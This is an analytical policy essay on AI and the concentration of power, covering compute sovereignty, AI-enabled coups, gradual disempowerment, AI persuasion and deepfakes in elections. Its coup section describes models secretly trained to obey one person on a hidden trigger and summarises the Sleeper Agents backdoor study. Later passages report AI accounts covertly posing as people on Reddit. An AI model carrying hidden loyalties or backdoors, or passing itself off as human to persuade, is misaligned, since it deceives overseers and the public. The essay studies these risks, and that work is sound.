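A country with its own data centres can keep essential services running during a dispute, protect sensitive records from foreign courts and bargain from a stronger position. It may also keep researchers who would otherwise leave. The Government of Canada points out that Canadian companies send money and sensitive data abroad when they rent foreign compute.

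But a data centre in Ontario still needs GPUs, and the strategy acknowledges that Canada relies on foreign factories for them. The Government of Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* budgets C$925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure, which is less than the expected cost of one of the largest training runs. Canada could run good models on this equipment but could hardly expect to compete with the companies that train the best ones.

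*Canada doesn’t need AI independence. It needs exit plans for critical sectors* (2026) argues that Canada cannot afford to build everything at home. It proposes "trusted hybrid sovereignty", in which Canada would use allied cloud companies for scale but keep legal control and the right to audit them.

An example with invented numbers shows how an exit plan can reduce the expected cost of losing an AI supplier. Suppose a province's hospitals have a 5% chance each year of losing their supplier, and each month without a replacement costs $100 million. If switching takes 12 months, the expected cost is $60 million a year. A tested exit plan that cuts the switch to one month reduces this to $5 million. A domestic system that removed the risk entirely would save only another $5 million a year, so the province would need other reasons to build one.

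But the plan fails if the replacement comes from the same country, because one government could cut off access to both suppliers at once. A useful plan would need a supplier in another country or an open-weight model that the province could run itself. The open model's small lag would hardly matter for sorting hospital referrals.

Canada also wants democracies to pool their researchers, compute and purchasing power to create an alternative to what its strategy calls "hegemons and hyperscalers" (dominant states and the largest cloud companies). Carney cited the Canadian developer Cohere's purchase of the German company Aleph Alpha, which created a firm worth about $20 billion with headquarters in both countries. An alliance could afford more than Canada can alone, but its members would still depend on one another and would have to trust that no future government would use that dependence against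 them.

The remedy also creates a domestic risk. The Canadian government plans to take stakes in some promising AI companies, become an important customer for Canadian technology and create a programme to certify trustworthy AI products. It could therefore own part of a company, buy that company's products and certify them as trustworthy. Officials could use any of these roles to favour the company or to demand favours from it.

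### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, clerks to run the state and workers to pay for it. If enough of them refuse, the ruler's orders fail. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within three hours.

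AI could make it easier to seize power by doing the work of people who might refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. The paper assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people and identifies three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed. If the new systems obey whoever has the highest level of access, an illegal order to arrest the opposition no longer passes through hundreds of people who could refuse or warn a journalist.

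Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person when a certain signal appears. Armies and ministries that adopted the model would then all be using a system secretly loyal to that person. If the model also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Developers can already plant hidden behaviour in AI models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour, though researchers at Anthropic later detected such behaviour fairly easily by measuring activity inside the models. Loyalty to a person would require much more judgement than reacting to a date.

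The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. For several months, a few executives or officials might be the only people who could use a model far better than any expert at planning, persuasion and hacking. With enough compute they could run a vast number of copies, while courts, journalists and political opponents had only older models. Secret loyalties would also be easier to plant in a system that few people could examine.

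The American partnership in the Take-Off scenario has this kind of advantage. The Government Office for Science describes it as directing millions of AI workers and making the most important decisions about military purchases. The office focuses on other countries, which lose influence because they can't compete, and says much less about what the partnership's leaders could do to American democracy.

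### Could it happen in a stable democracy?

Current AI cannot run an army, and armed forces replace equipment slowly, which are strong objections to predictions of an AI-enabled coup in the next year or two. Governments still have reason to plan for the possibility, because a command system they buy today may stay in use for decades, and rules about who can change its software are easier to write before anyone benefits from breaking them.

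Coups in rich, long-established democracies have been extremely rare, which is some reassurance. But if they have been rare because a plotter needs many helpers, that record is weak evidence about a world in which AI makes those helpers unnecessary. If they have been rare because courts, elections and free newspapers are strong, AI may change less. Both explanations are probably partly right, and past cases can't separate them well because every past coup needed human helpers.

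Automation could also make coups harder. A frightened conscript may obey an illegal order that an AI system trained to respect the constitution might consistently refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to stage coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying systems from several independent suppliers. Refusal is a good safeguard only if the plotters can't retrain the system. Somebody also has to decide which orders are illegal, and the two sides in a constitutional crisis may disagree about that.

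A coup plotter who seized the capital would still face strikes, protests and hostile foreign governments. Strikes have ended many regimes by stopping factories and railways. They would do less harm to an economy that ran mostly on AI, so the plotter's chances depend partly on how much of the civilian economy is already automated.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power and no AI system rebelled. According to the paper, the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because all three need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

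If AI became better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that kept their human managers would fall behind competitors that didn't, so most companies would replace them. Wages would make up a smaller part of the economy, and the state would come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. Those companies would then have more influence over laws, and AI would produce much of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions. Each change would make the others harder to resist, even though every decision along the way might have looked sensible.

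Oil states offer a partial comparison. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, countries would do best to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most workers.

Retired people are a good counterexample to the claim that influence requires economic usefulness. They do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. A defender of the claim could reply that retired people have allies in workers, who have parents and expect to grow old, and whom the state still needs. If nobody's work were necessary, people would have to rely on their votes without this support, which no country has tried.

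In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it hands decisions to AI and also loses every realistic way to recover its influence. Handing over decisions is not enough by itself, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

This distinction is useful because governments can check some of the ways they could reverse their reliance on AI. If a tax office uses AI for every decision and the AI fails, the office loses some efficiency, provided it can still replace the system and process appeals by hand. It loses much more if it has no other system and no staff who understand the rules.

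British officials describe a mild version of the process in their Transformation Economy scenario. People keep final approval over important decisions but override AI less and less, which gradually erodes their influence. The Government Office for Science adds that this would probably continue after 2030 even if the systems remained secure. It therefore doesn't think technical safety is enough to keep people in charge, and Kulveit and colleagues would agree. The scenario includes little about which decisions people should refuse to hand over, because the office leaves policy to the departments that use its work.

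### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Whereas the arguments about coups concern people who have too much control over AI, Barnett worries that a government might one day decide that further development is too dangerous but no longer be able to stop it.

To judge when that would happen, Barnett describes how an international halt might work. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would inspect one another's compliance and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

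Barnett then lists 15 ways governments could lose this option. Chips could spread to places that inspectors can't find. Developers could learn to train a model across many small sites. A company could publish a dangerous model, which would be almost impossible to reverse. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model.

Better algorithms are especially hard to control. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years at the slower rate, developers could match a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today by using about 3,700 chips for the same length of time. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding that many chips, but at the faster rate developers would need only one. Nobody knows whether the faster rate could last three years, but a limit on compute would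 be useless if it did.

Politics could also make it impossible to halt AI. If hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, a halt will look more expensive and voters may oppose it. AI companies already lobby against regulation, and Barnett expects them to become richer and more influential. They could also use their models to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics.

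Barnett classifies companies' influence as reversible, since a later government could reduce it. But companies could use that influence to deepen society's dependence on AI, which would be difficult to undo. The classifications are reasoned judgements, and nobody has a way to measure how close any of these 15 developments is to becoming irreversible.

That uncertainty is Barnett's main reason for acting early, since a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late. A critic could reply that the same reasoning would justify controls on almost any powerful technology. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and so has an interest in keeping one possible. But the first measures Barnett proposes are much cheaper than a halt. They include keeping track of chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and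 protecting whistleblowers, and governments could use the results even if they never stopped development.

Other proposals conflict with efforts to spread economic power. Barnett wants the chip industry to stay concentrated because a few factories are easier to monitor than many. Governments would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from the cloud. This would help inspectors, but it would send more customers to the cloud companies whose dominance worries the UK government. Canada's large data centres might still be acceptable, since inspectors care more about whether they can find and monitor a site than about who owns it. A university that wanted its own small cluster would probably have difficulty buying the chips.

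### What official assessments leave out

Governments have written much less about how they might abuse AI themselves than about powerful companies and foreign states. The table compares three published documents.

| Document | Power of companies | Power of foreign states | Abuse by the government itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, *Chronic Risks Analysis* | A full entry | A full entry on threats from states | No entry among the 26 risks |
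| Government Office for Science, *AI Scenarios 2030* | Two firms hold nearly all the market in one scenario | American and Chinese power in several scenarios | No scenario |
| Government of Canada, national AI strategy | Dependence on foreign cloud companies | A foreign government could withdraw a platform | Review of how privacy law covers the state; human oversight of important decisions |

Canada comes closest to covering the subject. It promises to keep people in charge of important decisions in public services, and it is reviewing the law on the government's use of personal information. These measures are useful limits on a careless or intrusive department, but they would do little to stop a leader who intended to break the law and controlled the systems that enforced it.

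The gap has innocent explanations. National risk assessments exist mainly to help the state protect the public, while Parliament, courts and auditors already have the job of restraining ministers. Officials may also believe, perhaps rightly, that this kind of abuse is very unlikely in Britain or Canada.

Saeri and colleagues found in their Delphi study that specialists nevertheless take the danger of centralised power seriously. Canada's Ottawa workshop also considered global tyranny by whoever controlled a superintelligence, but officials can much more easily imagine such a person in another country than in their own.

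A department would find it awkward to assess honestly whether its own minister might use AI to seize power. If the National Risk Register covered this risk, the reasonable worst-case scenario might involve a prime minister who used emergency powers to take sole control of police and military AI. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, would probably have to write the assessment. A parliamentary committee or the national auditor would be a better choice, if the law let its staff examine the AI systems and check who could change their instructions.

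### Sharing access without spreading weapons

Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on a few suppliers. It also lets researchers search the model for hidden loyalties, though the developer may keep a different version for itself.

Publishing a model's weights only partly balances political power, because power also depends on how many copies someone can run. If each copy needs eight chips, a government with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while a university with eight chips can run one. Open weights are therefore least effective as a check on a government whose advantage is in computing power. They add most to the risk of misuse when a single copy is dangerous, since a terrorist may need only one.

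The length of the delay before publication also matters, because a three-month lead in AI gives a small group little time to turn its advantage into lasting control of a country, while an 18-month lead gives it much more. A policy that slows the spread of dangerous models protects the public from criminals and terrorists, but it also lengthens the time during which the public must trust the people who already have those models.

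Putting the best models under strict state control could reduce theft and careless releases. Elected governments also have more right than private companies to decide matters of national security. But a single government project would give a few officials exclusive access to the models, and the head of government might be able to staff it with loyalists. Leaving the models with one private company would create a similar danger, because its executives would have that access instead. Strict monitoring of chips would also concentrate power if the government exempted its own military data centres, since it would then know about every rival project while hiding its own.

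Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing advanced AI with several groups that can check one another. A government could, for example, give courts, auditors, opposition parties and allied countries access through a monitored service without letting any of them copy the weights. This would increase the risk of misuse far less than publishing them would, because the operator would know who the users were and could stop dangerous requests.

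The operator could also read those requests or cut off a user's access. An opposition party preparing a court case against a minister could hardly rely on a model whose records the minister can see. At least one supplier would have to be outside the minister's control, and the law would have to guarantee the party's access to it before the dispute began.

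## Trust in information and in public institutions

An opposition party with its own access to AI would still have to convince voters that its evidence against a minister is real. Besides being used to smear innocent politicians, AI fakes can help a guilty minister, who could dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Voters who had seen good fakes might accept that.

Researchers can study AI persuasion more directly than coups or loss of control, because they can safely try to change volunteers' minds and measure the result. In text conversations, AI changes political opinions more than champion debaters do. There is little evidence so far that it has changed the result of an election.

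### What officials mean by trust

The House of Lords Library (2026), which briefs members of the UK's upper house, defines trust as expecting someone to perform well, whether by being loyal, telling the truth or keeping promises. People can take this attitude towards what they see and read, institutions such as Parliament, and AI itself, and officials call all of these trust. A voter who learns how easy it is to forge a video may come to trust videos less and a national broadcaster more.

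| Document | What people might stop trusting | Official concern |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 discussion paper | Mainly AI, but also information | The public would lose the benefits of AI |
| UK government, *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Government and the media | AI-enabled disinformation |
| UK government, guide to the 2026 risk register | Democratic institutions | Hostile states dividing communities |
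| House of Lords Library | Politicians and the political system | Disinformation and foreign interference |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026 | AI | The UK would gain less from AI |

Lower trust isn't always harmful. The House of Lords Library distinguishes mistrust (a reluctance to trust straight away) from distrust (an actively negative attitude). Checking where a video came from before sharing it is an example of mistrust, and election officials would like more people to do it. But people whose distrust leads them to assume that every video is fake can't learn anything from real ones.

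### Convincing fakes

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announcing that the election was cancelled. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the video urged her supporters not to vote. Another fake that month showed a Conservative MP, George Freeman, defecting to a rival party. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Freeman went to the police, who said the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

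A fake video can reduce trust in news even if few people believe it. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a video in which AI made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump. The versions that didn't reveal the forgery didn't fool significantly more people than the version that did, but they left more people unsure. Those who were unsure then trusted news on social media less.

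Uncertainty about whether a video is real does only mild harm when the video is about an insult, but more when it is about voting. A Connolly supporter who half believed the video might not have voted. Fakes have improved a great deal since 2020, so more people might well be deceived if the experiment were repeated.

### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Several of the researchers worked at AISI.

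Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then chatted with one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The researchers compared these participants' answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The average persuasive conversation with a model moved opinion by 9.4 points. Chatting with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In one experiment, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

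Giving an AI model personal information about a participant made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring arguments to them. Training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points. Instructions had a larger effect. A model told to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

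Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A small political group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to a frontier model, and a developer's safeguards wouldn't stop it.

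Instructing models to supply facts also made them less accurate. The table shows the share of checkable claims that the researchers' fact-checking system rated accurate.

| Model | Told to supply facts and evidence | Given other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about six such claims, and 16% were inaccurate. A participant would therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

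The false claims don't seem to explain why chatbots are persuasive. When the researchers told a large open-weight model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. After they accounted for the total number of claims, the false ones had no extra effect. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. A law against false claims by chatbots would therefore make political debate more accurate without necessarily making chatbots less persuasive, since a model could select only the true facts that supported the position it was arguing for.

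### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human debaters who had strong reasons to try hard. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
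|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the 56 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost, mainly because they couldn't type fast enough. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages and delayed each one by about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

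A platform could impose a similar limit on automated accounts. But a chatbot that only matches a champion debater is still very useful to a campaign, because the campaign can run thousands of copies at once. AI can also influence what people do, not just their opinions. In another of the experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

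These researchers paid their participants, but real campaigns have to find willing listeners. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have a conversation that moves their opinion by 9.4 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. Average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.2 points, and even that is a change in attitude, not in votes. If half of all voters had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 1.9 points.

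Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The owner of a popular chatbot might reach half of all voters, which hardly any campaign could do. A company that slightly biased its chatbot's answers would already have an audience, so the risk from such bias grows as the AI market becomes more concentrated.

### Many accounts with one operator

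People reasonably give more weight to a claim when several strangers make it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and each account is 1.5 times as likely to repeat a true rumour as a false one. After ten independent accounts have repeated it, the reader should raise the estimate to about 86%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as a single source, and the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

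Platforms used to catch many networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text. AI can give each account its own personality and opinions, and have it reply to people who argue with it. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) warns that groups of AI agents could coordinate such accounts, remember earlier conversations and change tactics as they learn what works. This is a forecast based on what AI agents can do, and the paper doesn't measure such a campaign.

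The closest thing to a field test was an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran without telling its subjects. Over several months, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor. Early results suggested that the comments were several times as persuasive as those of human users, but the researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in 2025. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about persuasion, but it does show that AI accounts could pass as people for months on a forum full of argumentative readers.

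Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors online debate around elections, considers coordinated false accounts a persistent threat but cautions against overestimating them because their number is limited.

An influence campaign may not need false accounts if the platform itself favours one side. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, said in October 2026 that the regulator had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election. According to Ball, such interference would probably require a social media company's involvement.

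### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit that a dishonest person gets when real evidence could plausibly be fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by a politician and then read the politician's response, which varied by group. In some groups, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

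Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of different parties when the evidence of misconduct was a written report. They had little effect when participants saw the misconduct on video. The claims didn't measurably reduce participants' trust in the media generally.

The finding about video is reassuring, but it is also the most likely to be out of date. The researchers did this work before the public could create realistic video from a written description. Denials that sounded absurd at the time may now seem reasonable, so the experiments need repeating with current technology.

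Governments can make it easier for people to dismiss real recordings as fake. In late 2026, British ministers rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no reliable way to tell what is real online, according to Mortimer. A politician filmed taking a bribe could now cite that statement to cast doubt on the footage.

### Democratic interference in the UK register

The July 2026 register has a new entry on interference in democracy. According to the description quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, it covers attacks on election infrastructure, a deteriorating online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could contribute to each of these, but the description doesn't mention it.

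Neither the government's guide to the National Risk Register nor the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) gives a likelihood or impact for democratic interference. Any score would depend heavily on the scenario. Somebody will almost certainly publish a fake video of a candidate within two years, so a scenario about attempted interference would get the top score for likelihood. A scenario in which interference changed who governed the country would be much less likely and far more serious.

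The register's two-year period for malicious threats also suits this risk poorly. The next general election doesn't have to take place until August 2029, more than three years after the new edition. Unless ministers call it early, officials who apply the usual period will score a risk to democracy over two years without a general election, though local elections and by-elections will still take place.

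The usual measures of impact don't fit well either, because a stolen election might kill nobody and cost little at first. Officials would have to rely on the register's other areas of impact, such as security and public behaviour, where evidence is thinner. The register also normally leaves slow changes, such as a deteriorating information space, to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

When the Cabinet Office announced the new entry, it cited recent measures to protect democracy, including tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations. These measures address foreign money, which is easier to define and trace than foreign influence over what people read.

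Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had described the threat more broadly in March. The House of Lords Library quotes its warning that a foreign state might do "just enough to cast lasting doubt" on the integrity of British politics. An attacker with that aim doesn't have to change any votes, and might achieve more if the campaign is clumsy enough to be exposed a week before polling day than if nobody notices it.

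### What other governments have found

Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, reviewed foreign interference in British politics for the government and reported in March 2026. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, he found it difficult to say how much effect the interference had had and saw no immediate crisis of democratic legitimacy. He wanted ministers to treat hostile online interference as a much higher priority, and pointed to France and Sweden as examples.

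The French agency Viginum detects and exposes foreign digital interference. Under the decree that created it, Viginum looks for foreign involvement, false or misleading content, large-scale artificial spread, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. Most of these tests don't depend on whether a claim is true, which reduces the risk that officials will police political opinion. Viginum helped expose Russian-linked campaigns around the Paris Olympics. On 11 June 2026, it accused an Israeli company, BlackCore, of interfering online before the Scottish parliamentary elections, though it was unclear who had hired the company.

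Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency analyses foreign influence campaigns, but its main task is to help public bodies, companies and the population resist them. In 2022 it publicly countered a campaign that spread widely without advanced AI and falsely claimed that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children.

In *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found reports of 60 AI-generated disinformation campaigns around 151 elections held worldwide in 2023 and 2024. The centre still judged such activity very unlikely to fundamentally undermine Canada's next federal election. During that election, in April 2025, Canadian officials exposed a campaign about Mark Carney on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. They linked it to the Chinese state and said it did not threaten a free and fair vote.

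American intelligence agencies reached a similar view before the 2024 presidential election, calling AI an accelerant of foreign influence but not yet a revolutionary tool. They have told the public less since then. The homeland section of the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, which oversees the agencies, covers border security, terrorism and the Arctic but has no heading for elections. According to Think Politics' *Intelligence report drops election threats for first time in a decade* (2026), Senator Mark Warner told a committee that the threat had not disappeared and that the agencies could no longer speak honestly about it.

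The omission is therefore poor evidence that foreign states have stopped. In an April statement, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described how the US government built up its election security work from 2017 and has since dismantled parts of it. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) instead draws on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. These reports can be valuable, but companies choose what to publish and have little reason to draw attention to campaigns they missed.

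### Has AI changed an election?

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 UK general election, and no clear evidence that they affected the result. Many experts had expected large numbers of deepfakes that year, when roughly half the world's adults lived in countries holding national elections.

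In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the cases in one worldwide collection weren't meant to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a real video misleadingly or hiring an actor. They concluded that demand for false stories matters more than the tools for making them.

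Earlier foreign campaigns also seem to have achieved less than many people feared. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with surveys they took during the 2016 presidential campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and most of these users were already strongly Republican. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

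But small effects are very hard to detect. To have a good chance of finding a one-percentage-point difference in how two groups vote, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. A study of 1,500 people can rule out a large effect but not one that would decide a very close race. Connolly won the Irish election easily despite the fake video, so that case can't show what a similar video would do in a closer contest. Rangarajan believes such a video "will move a significant amount of votes" in a British election.

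Most of the evidence for scepticism also predates the most persuasive chatbots and the best video generators. It gives good reason to doubt claims that AI has already transformed elections, but it is less useful for predicting how AI will affect the next one.

Tracing the effect of a particular campaign is harder still. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, from the British security research centre CREST, examines cases including speculation about the Princess of Wales's health in 2024 and disorder in Ballymena, Northern Ireland. It describes how foreign material reaches the public by complex routes, with unpredictable effects. A foreign account may repeat a British rumour, a British influencer may then pick it up, and nobody can tell how far the rumour would have spread without the foreign account.

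### Why surveys of trust seldom isolate AI

Only 12% of people in a British survey published in 2025 trusted governments to put the country before their party most of the time, according to figures collected by the House of Lords Library. Confidence in Parliament halved between 1990 and the early 2020s, so most of that fall happened before generative AI existed.

The recent figures are also mixed. In the Electoral Commission's survey of December 2024, 14% of people trusted politicians, up from 10% in the previous survey. Satisfaction with the process of voting was close to an all-time high. Trust in news from social media had risen, even though more people reported seeing misinformation there. These results would be surprising if AI were the main influence on trust.

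Researchers can't isolate AI's effect on trust in politicians with a yearly survey question on its own, because scandals, living costs and wars also affect trust across the whole country at the same time. There is no comparable group of voters who experienced everything except AI. Researchers could instead follow the same people for several years and record what AI content they saw, or randomly show some of them more of it.

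Surveys about exposure to deepfakes can't reliably measure how many people see, because people can't report a fake that fooled them and some will mistake real videos for fakes. In a poll for the think tank Demos, 30% of UK adults said they had seen political deepfakes or AI-generated content before the local elections of May 2026, according to The Independent's *UK faces ‘democratic emergency’ as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026). The figure measures how many people think they have seen such content, which may itself affect trust.

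### Warnings, labels and detectors

Warnings about false information can also reduce belief in true information. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes didn't help people recognise manipulated videos but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

A good warning about false news has to help people distinguish true items from false ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a person sees 1,000 news items, of which 950 are true, and a warning makes the person 10 percentage points less likely to believe any item. The warning prevents belief in five false items but also in 95 true ones. A politician who declares that nobody can trust anything online is therefore probably doing harm.

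Labels have a similar side effect. In a study of 4,976 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The effect was only a third as large as that of a label saying the headline was false.

Labels may also do little to reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments changed opinions by almost 10 points on average. Telling people that AI had written them made no significant difference, although most people believed the label. A label can warn people that a video is forged, but it doesn't change the quality of an argument.

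Somebody has to find fakes before they can be labelled or removed. The Electoral Commission is developing an AI system that should notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance. Unless the system is extremely accurate, the commission will have to deal with many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 videos about candidates is a significant deepfake, and the system catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the other videos. Among 100,000 videos, it would flag 90 deepfakes and 999 others, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

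This may be acceptable for a private alert, because a candidate usually knows at once whether a video is false. It would be unacceptable for automatic removal or a criminal charge, which supports the ministers' worry about a ban. But courts don't have to rely on detection software. Witnesses could testify that a speech never took place, and investigators could look for the person who made the video. The lack of a reliable detector is a better argument against requiring platforms to remove every deepfake instantly than against punishing someone who made one to mislead voters.

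### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a file came from, so people don't have to judge whether it looks fake. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone has altered even one pixel without recording the change, the code no longer matches.

Such a record could weaken the liar's dividend, because a journalist could show that a video of a bribe came unaltered from a particular camera. It can't prove that the scene was genuine, since someone could have pointed the camera at a screen showing a fake. Most ordinary videos have no such record, so it can't help with them, and a missing record isn't evidence of forgery.

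Feng and colleagues (2023) tested provenance information on 595 people in the US and UK. The information often led them to doubt deceptive images and videos, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, they sometimes disbelieved honest ones too. This could easily happen in practice, because many platforms discard provenance records when users upload files. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that the video wasn't real.

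### Exposing campaigns

Governments can also tell the public who is behind a campaign. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation*, tested labels that identified a YouTube video as coming from a channel funded by the Russian government. The labels reduced the video's effect on beliefs, but only when they were prominent enough to notice. This is some evidence that naming the source helps people as they watch. The study doesn't show whether a government announcement days or weeks later changes the minds of people who have already seen the video.

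Announcing that a false story is circulating can also spread it further or make people doubt an election that was secure. The stakes can be high. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed.

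In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether an incident threatens a free and fair election and therefore requires a public announcement. Officials can also report smaller incidents, as they did with the WeChat campaign, so that they do not have to choose between saying nothing and raising an alarm. The Brennan Center similarly wants AI and social media companies to report regularly on the foreign campaigns that use their services, including the size of each one. This would help voters distinguish a campaign that reached millions of people from one that reached a few hundred.

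## International security: arms races, escalation and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Governments worry that AI could make war more likely or more destructive. Rival states may neglect safety because each fears that the other will build the most capable systems first. In a crisis, AI could give leaders bad advice or leave them less time to think. Dangerous capabilities can also spread from the country that developed them to others that steal, copy or download them.

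No country has fought a war over advanced AI, so much of the evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments with volunteers and simulated crises.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams, which could be companies or countries, would give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

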